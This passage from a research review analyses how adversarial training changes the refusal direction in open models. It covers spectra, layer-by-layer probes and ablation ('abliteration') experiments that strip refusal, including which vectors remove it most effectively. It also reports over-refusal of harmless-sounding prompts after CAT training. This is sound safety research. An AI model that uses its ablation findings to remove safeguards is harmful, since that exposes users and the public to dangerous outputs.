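The example also shows why a model that resists bounded perturbations may not resist ablation. Model A could move its harmful prompts to (30, 0) and withstand a far stronger adversary, but ablation has no norm budget, so it would still remove the whole component, however long it was. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the budget from their embedding attack, it broke every model they had trained. Some later methods use the refusal direction itself as the perturbation during training, but in CAT, CAPO and both forms of latent training, the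 way the model represents refusal internally is a by-product of the optimisation.

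## Spectral and layer-by-layer measurements after adversarial training

Adversarial training objectives don't specify how a model represents refusal, so researchers have to measure it in trained models. In a short 2025 workshop study, Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They measured how the differences between harmful and harmless prompts are spread over singular directions, and how the refusal signal varies from layer to layer.

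### The three models

The first version was the chat model as Meta released it. The other two added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, trained using code from Casper and colleagues. One adapter was trained to withstand perturbed token embeddings. The other was trained to withstand perturbations of the residual stream at layer 4 of 32, where Casper's team had found that latent training worked best. The perturbations were untargeted, so the results may not hold for the targeted method of Sheshadri and colleagues, which perturbs four layers at once.

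Abbas and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They computed each model's refusal vector at the last token position in layer 14, which Arditi and colleagues had selected for the same model. To get the spectra, they applied SVD to the differences between paired prompts. They expected latent training to spread the refusal signal over more directions.

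### The spectra

The table gives the explained-variance shares. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | All other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.43% | 4.76% | 45.81% |
| Embedding training | 43.76% | 4.79% | 51.45% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 26% |

Embedding training changed the spectrum little, though the first direction's share fell somewhat. After LAT, the first direction's share was about 5 percentage points higher than in the original model, and the second direction's share was four times as large. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the total, up from 54%. Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT had concentrated the refusal signal, contrary to what they expected.

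In an earlier forum post, the same researchers described refusal in the LAT model as "more distributed". Both descriptions fit the numbers. The signal is more concentrated because the first two directions account for more of it than in the original model, and more distributed because the LAT model has two large directions instead of one. The first direction's share was about ten times the second's in the original model and less than three times the second's after LAT.

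For an attack that ablates a single vector, the first direction's share matters more than the combined share of the first two. A vector along the first direction would remove about 54% of the squared size of the differences in the LAT model, compared with 49% in the original. This gain is small, and the growth of the second direction doesn't add to it. The 74% figure therefore does little to explain why a single vector from the LAT model should be unusually effective, although the researchers use it for that purpose.

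The forum post also swaps the figures for the other two models, giving about 49% for embedding training and 44% for the original. The later paper gives the opposite order in both its text and its graph caption, so that order is probably correct. If the post were right, embedding training would have raised the first direction's share by about 6 points instead of lowering it, and the rise after LAT would be about 10 points instead of 5. The growth in the second direction's share is about the same either way, because that share is just under 5% in both of the other models.

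The shares come from one adapter of each kind and one set of 100 pairs, and they have no error estimates. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than embedding training and sensitive to the choice of layer, so another training run might give a different first share. The fourfold rise in the second share is harder to explain by chance.

It is less clear that the latent perturbations caused the rise, because the study has no adapter trained with random perturbations or with none. Casper's team did include a random-perturbation control. The embedding adapter is a partial control. The large second direction did not appear after embedding training, so if both adapters learned from the same data, extra training alone probably did not create it. However, Abbas's team changed the training settings between the two adapters and does not report the training data.

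### What a share can show

Refusal's share of the total squared size in a model can rise because the refusal signal grows or because everything else shrinks. For example, if refusal accounts for 49 units and everything else for 51, training that reduces everything else to 26 can raise refusal's share from 49% to 49 ÷ 75 = 65% without strengthening the refusal signal.

The same problem affects the measurements of Llama 2. If the total for the original model is 100 units, the shares after LAT are compatible with very different changes in size:

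| | First direction | Second direction | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 45.8 | 100 |
| LAT, if the first direction kept its size | 49.4 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 91.5 |
| LAT, if the second direction kept its size | 12.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 23.8 |

In the second row, LAT has built up a new direction and removed about half of the remaining variation. In the third row, it has built up no new direction, and the first direction has lost about three-quarters of its squared size. Publishing the singular values would settle which row is closer to the truth. Researchers would also need the overall length of the hidden states. A transformer rescales each hidden state before the next layer uses it, so a refusal signal of fixed size has less influence if the rest of the hidden state has grown.

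Adversarial training may also concentrate hidden states when refusal isn't involved. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a further billion tokens of web text, one with ordinary training and six with embedding adversarial training of varying strength. All seven were trained to predict the next token, with no refusals.

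Elimadi measured how quickly the variance of the residual stream falls from the largest direction to the smaller ones. If the variance along the i-th direction is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when α = 1, and a hundredth when α = 2. α rose with the strength of the adversarial training, meaning that the variance fell faster.

A rise in the leading shares of a refusal matrix could be a side effect of this kind of general change. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose because GPT-2 Small is not a chat model and embedding training did not raise the first share in Llama 2. A simple control would compute the same spectrum for differences between two groups of harmless prompts. If the leading shares also rose for harmless prompts, the change would not be specific to refusal.

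### Centring and pairing

Abbas and colleagues do not report whether they subtracted the mean from the difference matrix before applying SVD, or which layer the differences came from. The mean of the differences is the refusal vector, so for n pairs,

total squared size = n × (length of the refusal vector)² + total squared distance of the differences from their mean

Without centring, both the refusal vector and the scatter around it contribute to the total. When the refusal vector is long compared with the scatter, the first singular direction lies close to the refusal vector. A share of 49% would then mean that about half of the total comes from a shift common to all the pairs.

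With centring, only the second term remains, so the leading direction could reflect topic, length or phrasing. A rise in its share would not show that the refusal vector had become longer or a better summary of refusal, so the spectrum would no longer support the claim that ablation is more effective.

The numbers look more like the result of an uncentred analysis. In the original model, the share falls from 49% for the first direction to 5% for the second, as it would if one common shift dominated. Labunets found a similar pattern in OLMo-2 1B in a related matrix, whose rows show how a training step on a refusal would move the hidden state for each prompt. Without centring, the leading direction of that matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the matrix's mean. This makes an uncentred analysis of Llama 2 plausible, but a centred matrix can also have one dominant direction, so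 we can't tell from the spectrum whether the analysis was centred.

Because each harmful prompt is paired with an unrelated harmless one, the scatter of their differences is, on average, the scatter of the harmful prompts plus that of the harmless prompts. A second direction could therefore grow because LAT changed how the model represents harmless instructions.

Another possible explanation is that LAT changed how the refusals begin. At the last token before the reply, part of the hidden state reflects the first word the model is about to produce. Labunets kept the weights of OLMo-2 1B fixed and found that choosing prompts whose refusals began with more varied words raised the stable rank of the refusal differences in the middle and later layers, but not in the early ones. If LAT led Llama 2 to split its refusals between two common openings, this might have produced a larger second direction.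 The choice of layer could also affect the result.

The 20% share shows that a second direction is present in the differences, but not whether it affects refusal. The Llama 2 study ablated only difference-of-means vectors. Ablating the second direction by itself would test whether it has an effect.

### Differences between layers

To see where harmful and harmless prompts become distinct, Abbas and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They plotted the prompts along the top two directions at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. The two groups became separable in much later layers in the LAT model than in the other two models.

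The overlap was greater even at layer 2, although the adversary perturbed layer 4. Any change in the hidden states at layer 2 must come from changes to the model at or before that layer. Training can change those earlier weights because they help produce the hidden state that the adversary perturbs, so the loss depends on them too.

The researchers first took the overlap as a sign that a single direction could not capture refusal in the LAT model, which seems to conflict with their reading of the spectra. Both results can hold, because the plots do not include layer 14 and groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be clearly separated along another axis. For example, prompts might vary by topic along two axes, with variances of 9 and 4, while on a third axis every harmful prompt sits at +1 and every harmless one at −1, giving a variance of 1. PCA would pick the first two axes,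 and the groups could overlap completely in the plot, but a cut-off at 0 on the third axis would sort every prompt correctly. Training a simple linear classifier at each layer and testing it on new prompts would measure separability better.

Abbas's team also tested whether LAT had moved the refusal signal to another layer. They computed a refusal vector at each layer and ablated it in the model it came from. The vector from layer 14 was the most effective in all three models. This is evidence against a large shift between layers, and it means that comparisons based on layer 14 do not put the LAT model at a disadvantage. The refusal direction could still have changed within layer 14.

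The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so the best layer may come after the one where the model creates the signal. A vector from layer 14, for example, can reflect computation in much earlier layers. The signal also doesn't have to peak sharply at one layer. In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, Labunets found that vectors from layers 7 to 10 all had large effects.

In the LAT model, ablating the vectors from layers 2 to 4 produced many invalid replies, and at layers 2 and 3 every reply was invalid. The ablation broke the model, so these results provide no evidence about refusal. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations at layer 4 might explain the invalid replies there, but they have no explanation for layers 2 and 3.

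The overlap in the early layers might be part of the reason. Where harmful and harmless prompts have almost the same mean, the vector between the means is short and may mostly reflect incidental features of the prompts. Ablation uses only the vector's direction, so a short, poorly estimated vector can do as much damage as a long one. Ablating random directions in the same layers would show whether the LAT model is fragile to ablation there in general.

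### Directions and components

Singular directions do not show which attention heads (the parallel units in the attention part of a layer) and MLPs added the signal to the hidden state. A concentrated spectrum can come from a few of these components or from many.

In Gemma 2 2B, Siu and colleagues traced a single refusal direction to 13 of 27 candidate components, five of them attention components and eight MLPs. Across the four models they studied, the selected components accounted for 50% to 63% of the refusal vector, and the rest came from many small contributions. The attention components made the largest individual contributions. In Qwen3 4B, two of the selected MLPs had outputs that opposed the refusal direction.

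Measuring individual attention heads and MLPs can reveal changes that a spectrum would not show. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. When they added an adversarial string of tokens to a harmful request, these heads shifted their attention from the request to the string, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Adversarial training might protect a model by keeping these heads' attention on the request, by getting other heads to write to the refusal direction, or by strengthening the MLPs' contribution to it, and any of these changes could leave the spectrum much the same.

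Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, developed a test that could help tell these apart. They scored each head by how far its output pointed along the refusal direction, switched off the highest-scoring heads, and counted harmful replies to 50 AdvBench prompts. In Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, some of the same heads ranked near the top for every prompt. Switching off a moderate number of heads made the four models they tested much less safe. With around 200 heads off, the replies became too short or incoherent to interpret.

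They then fine-tuned the models on refusals while randomly switching off half of the attention heads at each step. Harmful replies then increased much more slowly as they removed the top-scoring heads. The success rates of four jailbreak attacks on Llama 2 fell from 38–100% to below 1%. Random dropout is not adversarial training, because no adversary chooses which heads to disable. The experiment also used the original models as the baseline, so the extra refusal training may explain part of the improvement. Still, it shows that training can measurably change how widely refusal is spread across attention heads.

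No published study appears to have made spectral or layer-by-layer measurements of refusal in adversarially trained models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) covers a related subject, but it locates important components to make adversarial training more efficient. It also reports that a latent defence was ineffective when it covered only the last token at the last layer, and that robustness improved substantially when the defence covered several final tokens at an earlier layer.

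Elimadi's experiments on GPT-2 Small provide the closest measurement, though on a task unrelated to refusal. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then looked for the connections between heads and MLPs that each model needed. To test them, Elimadi kept the most important connections, replaced the signals on all the others with signals from a sentence in which the names were swapped, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.

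The table compares the ordinary model with the most robust one. Each count is the first size on a coarse grid that reached the given level.

| Share of the preference kept | Connections needed, ordinary training | Connections needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The adversarially trained model had simpler hidden states by spectral measures, but it needed fewer connections only to reproduce the higher shares of the behaviour. It needed more to reproduce 70%. Elimadi found the same advantage at 90% and 95% in the other adversarially trained models and in a pair trained on different text. Which model looks more concentrated therefore depends on the share chosen. This choice would also affect a study of refusal, because the component sets that Siu and colleagues identified kept different shares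 of the full effect in different models, so even their sizes are not strictly comparable.

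## Ablation experiments on whether refusal resists or moves

Abbas and colleagues ablated refusal vectors in their three Llama 2 models and counted how often each model still refused. This tested how removing the refusal signal changes a model's replies, which spectra of the signal don't show.

The researchers used 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 that GPT-4 wrote for the experiment. Keyword matching did not reliably detect refusals, so they read every reply. The table gives the refusal rates after ablation, with standard errors in parentheses. A lower rate means the ablation removed more refusal.

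| Model | Own vector | Original vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.38% (1.77) | the same vector |
| Embedding training | 38.08% (2.13) | 24.04% (1.87) |
| LAT | 16.92% (1.64) | 25.77% (1.91) |

Abbas and colleagues do not report how often the two trained models refused without ablation. Arditi and colleagues found that the original chat model almost never gives harmful answers without ablation, so ablation clearly removed most of its refusals. The same is probably true of the trained models, but a small difference between them could have existed before ablation.

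### Which differences exceed the noise

The standard error measures how much a refusal rate would typically vary between samples of prompts. For a rate p on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the original model, it is √(0.2038 × 0.7962 ÷ 520) = 0.0177, or 1.77 percentage points.

When two rates come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For the LAT model and the original model, each under its own vector, it is √(1.64² + 1.77²) = 2.41 points. The LAT model's rate is 3.46 points lower, which is 1.4 standard errors. By convention, a difference counts as significant at about 2. The same calculation gives the following results for the other comparisons:

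| Comparison | Difference in refusal rate | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| LAT model against original model, own vectors | −3.5 points | 1.4 |
| Embedding-trained model against original model, own vectors | +17.7 points | 6.4 |
| Embedding-trained model against original model, original vector | +3.7 points | 1.4 |
| LAT model against original model, original vector | +5.4 points | 2.1 |
| Embedding-trained model, own vector against original vector | +14.0 points | 5.0 |
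| LAT model, own vector against original vector | −8.9 points | 3.5 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own vector than the original model was. Their results do not support this, because the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily come from the choice of prompts. The embedding-trained model's lead under its own vector is far too large to come from the choice of prompts.

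These calculations treat the samples as separate, but every model answered the same 520 prompts. A paired test would be better. It ignores the prompts on which two models behave alike and looks only at those on which they differ. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used such a test, the exact McNemar test, to compare models on the same 972 prompts. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal by editing a model's weights.)

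Whether the LAT result is statistically significant could depend on the choice of test. The original model refused 106 prompts and the LAT model 88, a difference of 18. In a paired test, this difference is roughly 18 ÷ √d standard errors, where d is the number of prompts that only one of the models refused. If the two models' refusals were unrelated, d would be about 158 and the difference would again be 1.4 standard errors. If the models mostly refused the same prompts and d were 60, it would be 2.3. The difference would pass the usual threshold for significance if d were below about 84. Publishing the refusals prompt by prompt would allow d to be calculated.

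Neither test covers the variation between training runs, since the study has only one adapter of each kind.

### A poor estimate of the direction

The embedding-trained model looks the most resistant when each model has its own vector ablated. It still refuses 38% of the requests, compared with 20% for the original model. Ablating the original model's vector, computed before the extra training, lowers the embedding-trained model's refusal rate further, to 24%.

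Much of the apparent resistance thus comes from estimating the direction poorly. When the researchers use the original vector, the embedding-trained model's lead falls from 17.7 points to 3.7, which is within the noise. Someone who tested only each model's own vector would conclude that embedding training had made refusal much harder to remove.

It isn't clear why the model's own vector is so poor. Too few prompts is an unlikely reason, because results stopped changing once the researchers used about 100 examples. The wrong layer is also unlikely, since layer 14 gave the most effective vector in all three models. But they computed the vector only at the last token position, and another position might have worked better for this model. In the spectrum, the first direction's share of the differences was lower after embedding training, so a single vector may have summarised them less well. That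 drop was only about 6 percentage points, though, and the original vector is also a single vector.

The LAT model shows the opposite pattern. Ablating its own vector leaves a refusal rate of 17%, and ablating the original vector leaves 26%, so the signal has probably shifted a little. If the model refused nearly every request before ablation, the original vector removed about 74 percentage points of refusal and its own vector about 83. The original vector would then be about nine-tenths as effective as the model's own, which is too close to say that the signal has relocated.

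### Original and own vectors in other models

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on more kinds of training in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, while evaluating their own defence. They chose their vectors with the search method of Arditi and colleagues. They measured attack success on 500 test prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so here a higher number means that ablation worked better.

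Besides CAT and targeted LAT, they tested three kinds of training that have no gradient-based adversary:

- Plain refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.
- Recovery training also shows the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply and trains it to refuse from there.
- Circuit-breaker training disrupts the hidden states that lead to harmful text, and often makes the model produce nonsense instead.

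The table gives attack success in percent.

| Model | Training | No attack | Original vector | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 2.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| | Plain refusal | 0.2 | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| | Recovery | 0.6 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.4 | 48.0 | 1.2 |
| | Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | None added | 0.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| | Plain refusal | 0.0 | 20.7 | 73.3 |
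| | Recovery | 0.0 | 16.3 | 80.6 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.2 | 7.9 | 66.0 |
| | CAT | 0.0 | 0.6 | not reported |
| Gemma 7B | None added | 4.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| | Plain refusal | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| | Recovery | 0.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.4 | 27.8 | 39.5 |

In Llama 3, targeted LAT neither made refusal resist ablation nor moved it. Ablating the LAT model's own vector succeeded on 91.0% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for the model without LAT, a difference of less than one standard error. Ablating the original vector still succeeded on 87.5%, about 2.6 standard errors below the model without LAT. The original vector may therefore have lost a little of its effect, much as it did in the Llama 2 model with untargeted LAT.

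The LAT model was nevertheless very robust to some text attacks. GCG succeeded on 2.0% of prompts against the LAT model, compared with 62.0% against the model with plain refusal training. Prefilling succeeded on 0.0% and 82.7%, respectively. CodeAttack, which exploits weaker safety training on code, still succeeded on 49.2% of prompts against the LAT model. Both refusal vectors also worked better on the LAT model than on the other model, so a model can withstand some text attacks well and still depend on a direction that is easy to remove.

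### Signs of relocation

The results for Llama 2 with circuit breakers suggest much more clearly that refusal moved. Ablating the original vector succeeded on only 7.9% of prompts, but ablating a newly computed vector succeeded on 66.0%. If Xie and colleagues had tested only the original vector, the model would have seemed almost immune to ablation.

Some advantage for the new vector is expected, because the search picks the candidate that works best in the trained model. But the same search gave the new vector an advantage of at most 13 points in Llama 3 and Gemma, so this selection does not fully explain the 58-point gap in Llama 2.

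Plain refusal training produced nearly the same pattern in Llama 2, with 20.7% for the original vector and 73.3% for the new one. Recovery training produced a slightly larger gap than circuit breakers did. Relocation in this model therefore doesn't require an adversary or direct pressure on hidden states. Attributing relocation after adversarial training to the adversary requires a comparison model trained on the same data without perturbations. The Llama 2 study by Abbas's team has no such model.

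One possible cause is the wording of the refusals. Fine-tuning data often contain refusals that another model wrote, and Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that these can differ in tone or structure from the trained model's own. Learning to refuse in a new style could change the hidden states just before the reply, where researchers usually compute the vector. Xie and colleagues did not test this. They also do not report which layers and positions the new vectors came from, so it is unclear where the signal moved.

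The same training had different effects on the other models. On Gemma, plain refusal training left both vectors about as effective as before, while circuit breakers reduced their success rates to 27.8% and 39.5%, which looks more like resistance than relocation.

In Llama 3, circuit breakers reversed the pattern seen in Llama 2. Ablating the original vector succeeded on 48.0% of prompts, while ablating the model's own vector succeeded on only 1.2%. The result for the original vector shows that refusal could still be removed. The model's own vector was a poor estimate of the refusal direction, as in the embedding-trained Llama 2. Circuit breakers change the hidden states of harmful prompts in ways that have little to do with refusal, and the difference of means may have picked up those changes. Ablating the model's own vector might also have produced nonsense, which the attack success rate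 would count as a failure.

The success rate from ablating a model's own refusal vector also depends on how researchers construct that vector. In Llama 3 without adversarial training, Xie and colleagues tried several constructions besides the difference of means. Success ranged from 46.8% for a vector chosen to be representationally independent of the others to 90.6% for one chosen only to be orthogonal. They did not report results for these alternatives on models trained with LAT, CAT or circuit breakers, so a model that resists ablation of its difference-of-means vector might still be vulnerable to ablation of a better one.

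### The missing figure for CAT

Among the adversarial methods, CAT on Llama 2 gave the lowest success rate for an original vector, 0.6% (3 of 500 prompts). Without a success rate for a vector computed from the CAT-trained model itself, refusal could have either become resistant to ablation or moved to a different direction. In the same model, plain refusal training reduced the original vector's success rate from 90.4% to 20.7%, but a new vector still removed refusal easily.

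Xie and colleagues put a dash in place of the own-vector result, without explanation. No candidate vector may have passed their tests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found no candidate that passed the selection filters for five of its twelve models, and dropped the limit on how much ablation could change harmless replies. Ablating the resulting vectors still doubled those models' vulnerability to plain harmful requests, so the lack of a passing candidate doesn't mean that refusal resists ablation.

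The results table gives this explanation some support. The own-vector column is also blank for every version of Mistral 7B, for which Xie and colleagues took the transferred vector from the model after refusal training. The untrained Mistral gave harmful answers to 36.7% of the requests without any attack, so it may have refused too inconsistently to yield a good vector. But they reported 1.2% for circuit breakers on Llama 3, so a weak vector alone did not keep a result out of the table. The CAT result could also be missing for a practical reason, such as a failed run.

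Coalson and Hong provide more direct evidence. They ablated difference-of-means vectors in four models and scored the replies to 200 harmful prompts with the HarmBench judge. Attack success was between 0.0% and 0.5% (one harmful reply) after CAT, and between 0.0% and 56.5% after targeted LAT. The main text does not specify whether they recomputed the vectors for each trained model. If they did, the results would suggest that models trained with CAT also resist ablation of their own vectors.

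A very low success rate may also mean that the model refuses too much. Coalson and Hong gave the models 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 3 answered 98% of them before CAT and 18% afterward. If a model refuses almost anything that resembles a harmful request, some of its refusals may not depend on the direction that separates ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. But in the evaluation by Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 refused only 17.5% of 200 borderline harmless prompts after CAT, compared with 51.0% after plain refusal training, so excessive refusal is a poor explanation for the 0.6% success rate.

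### A different form of ablation

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, also ablated refusal in models trained with CAT and LAT, and their results make CAT look much less resistant. They changed the ablation formula to

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

where m is the mean hidden state on harmless prompts. Ordinary ablation sets the component along r to zero. This version sets it to the average value for harmless prompts.

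In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the harmful mean is (5, 5), the harmless mean is (2, 1), and r = (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary ablation moves the harmful mean to (0.8, −0.6), where neither kind of prompt normally lies. Since r·m = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the revised formula adds 2r = (1.2, 1.6), which moves the harmful mean to (2, 1), the same point as the harmless mean. Yu and colleagues adopted the revised formula because setting the component to zero had noticeably damaged the models in small early experiments. They also used a separate vector for each layer.

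The experiments used 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without ablation and then with it.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.4 → 53.3 | 41.1 → 85.6 | 28.7 → 92.8 |
| Plain refusal | 4.9 → 50.8 | 13.5 → 70.0 | 5.1 → 44.2 |
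| R2D2 | 4.8 → 43.9 | 5.6 → 44.6 | not tested |
| CAT | 7.4 → 36.5 | 9.7 → 67.2 | 4.4 → 64.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3 → 45.0 | not tested | not tested |

CAT reduced the success of ablation in all three models, but plain refusal training often did as well or better. CAT beat plain refusal training by 14 points in Llama 3 and 3 points in Mistral, but did worse by 20 points in Gemma. With 400 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 3.5 points, so only the Mistral difference is within the noise. The effect of adding the adversary therefore varies between models and can be negative.

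To test LAT, Yu and colleagues used the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri's team had released. Ablation succeeded on 45.0% of prompts, compared with 50.8% for plain refusal training, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. As in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, targeted LAT gave Llama 3 little or no protection against ablation beyond that of refusal training alone.

Absolute success rates are hard to compare across studies. Ablation succeeded on 53.3% of prompts in the untrained Llama 3 here and on 92.5% in the evaluation by Xie and colleagues, but the two studies used different vectors, formulas, prompts and judges. A trained model's rate can therefore be safely compared only with the untrained model's rate in the same study.

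### Why the results for embedding training conflict

The two experiments on Llama 2 gave very different results for embedding training. With the original vector ablated, the embedding-trained model of Abbas and colleagues still refused 24% of requests, so it could have given harmful answers to as many as 76%. The CAT model of Xie and colleagues gave harmful answers to 0.6%.

The original vector is probably not the reason. Both teams started from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and based their vectors on the work of Arditi and colleagues. Ablation also worked well in both studies on the model without adversarial training, leaving 20% of refusals in one and giving 90% attack success in the other.

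Scoring could account for part of the gap, because Abbas's team counted refusals and Xie's team counted harmful answers. If ablation makes a model produce nonsense, both the refusal rate and the attack success rate fall, so the attack appears to work by the first measure and fail by the second. Scoring could explain the whole gap only if almost every non-refusal from the embedding-trained model were harmless or incoherent.

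The difference in training loss is a more convincing explanation. Abbas and colleagues used untargeted perturbations, while CAT uses targeted ones and has an away loss that trains the model directly against the harmful reply. Ablation might stop a CAT model from refusing without making it likely to give the harmful answer. Its low attack success rate would then come from the training against harmful replies and would not require a more robust refusal direction.

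The training data probably matter as well. CAT trains on harmful requests and always uses the same short refusal. Abbas and colleagues do not report their data, but they adapted code written to make models forget undesirable text, so their adapters may have been trained on few refusals or none. Labunets found that training on more varied refusal openings weakened ablation, so if a fixed refusal were the main influence, CAT should be easy to ablate. Ablation success rates for CAT are instead near zero, which is another reason to suspect the away loss.

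Researchers could test this by training Llama 2 using CAT with and without the away loss. They would ablate the original vector and a new one in each model, then count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately. If the away loss is responsible, the complete CAT model should refuse less after ablation but rarely give a harmful answer, while the model trained without that loss should give many.

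### Open models in late 2026

Newer open models do not consistently resist direction ablation. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that, after ablation, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. Young tested the models with reasoning switched off, but *Beyond a Single Direction* finds that a chain of thought can contribute to refusal, which makes reasoning models more robust to interventions on hidden states alone.

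## Transfer experiments between related models

Abbas and colleagues also ablated the LAT model's refusal vector in the other two Llama 2 models. The refusal rate was then 10.77% in the original model and 13.65% in the embedding-trained one, the lowest rates in the study. The table compares the LAT model's vector with the original model's.

| Model | Refusal rate, original vector | Refusal rate, LAT vector | Drop in points | Drop in standard errors |
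|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.38% | 10.77% | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Embedding training | 24.04% | 13.65% | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| LAT | 25.77% | 16.92% | 8.9 | 3.5 |

Replacing the original vector with the LAT vector lowered refusal by about 9 to 10 points in every model, which is too much for the choice of prompts to explain. Ablation uses only a vector's direction, so the LAT vector's stronger effect can't come from greater length.

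### Vector strength and model robustness

LAT seems to have produced both a stronger refusal vector, meaning that ablating it removes more refusal from a given model, and a more robust model, meaning that more refusal remains after a given vector is ablated. With either vector ablated, the LAT model refuses more than the other two. Its lead over the original model is 5.4 points (2.1 standard errors) with the original vector and 6.2 points (2.9 standard errors) with the LAT vector. Its lead over the embedding-trained model is within the noise.

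Comparing each model under its own vector changes both the model and the vector. With the original vector, the LAT model refuses 5.4 points more than the original model. Switching the LAT model to its own vector then lowers refusal by 8.9 points, for a net fall of 3.5. Abbas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which LAT makes a model more robust to other models' vectors but more vulnerable to its own. The full results can be described more simply by saying that the LAT vector is strong in all three models and leaves the most refusal in the LAT model itself.

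The embedding-trained model's vector was tested only on that model, where it left 38% of refusals in place, so it is unknown whether the vector is also weak on other models.

A model's own vector usually works better than a borrowed one when it has been optimised for that model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took trained steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change behaviour, and swapped them between models of the same family. The vectors improved mathematical reasoning, and in base models, borrowed ones gave between 28% and 74% of the gain from the model's own. A vector computed as a difference of means is not optimised for its model, so a related model can supply a better one.

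### A cleaner estimate of a shared direction

The three models may share a refusal direction that the LAT vector estimates more accurately. Suppose refusal depends on a unit direction t, and a hidden state has a signal of size s along it. Let v be the estimated unit vector, and c its cosine similarity with t. Ablating v changes the signal from st to

s(t − cv)

The part still pointing along t has size s(1 − c²). For example, let t = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and the signal be (10, 0):

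- v·x = 0.8 × 10 = 8
- x' = (10, 0) − 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, −4.8)

The first entry has fallen from 10 to 3.6, so 36% of the signal is left. With a cosine of 0.95, only about 10% would be left. So a fairly small improvement in the estimated vector can remove most of the signal that a weaker estimate leaves.

The refusal rate does not necessarily fall in proportion to the signal. If a model refuses whenever the signal is above some threshold, a drop from 36% to 10% could change many replies or none. Later layers can also add the signal back, though the ablation then acts on it again.

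The original vector's error could come from differences in topic and phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the original vector has a refusal component of 4 and an unrelated component of 3. Its length is 5, so its cosine with the refusal direction is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If LAT shrank only the unrelated component, to 1.3, the cosine would rise to 0.95.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) studied a parallel case, languages within a single model, by computing refusal vectors from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik prompts in Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

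| Language of the requests | No ablation | Vector from the same language | English vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 95.5 | 99.8 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 72.2 | 97.7 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 92.0 | 99.1 |

In all three other languages, the English vector removed more refusal than the language's own vector. Ablating the Bashkir vector even made the model refuse more Bashkir requests. The hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in English, which would make the difference between their means easier to estimate. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik vectors are too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably.

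The parallel is imperfect. Qwen rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik, so there was little refusal to measure, but Llama 2 refuses nearly all harmful requests, so any error in its vector would have to come from something else. The layer may also matter, because the Bashkir vectors most resembled the English ones several layers after the one Ivanova used.

In extreme cases, a model may refuse to write the examples needed to compute its own vector by the standard method. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports this for an "evil" persona in the open model gpt-oss-20b. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still produced the behaviour in the unmodified model.

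### More features of refusal

Abbas and colleagues prefer another explanation. They suggest that the perturbations in LAT lead the model to represent refusal more comprehensively, so a vector computed from that representation covers more of what refusal involves.

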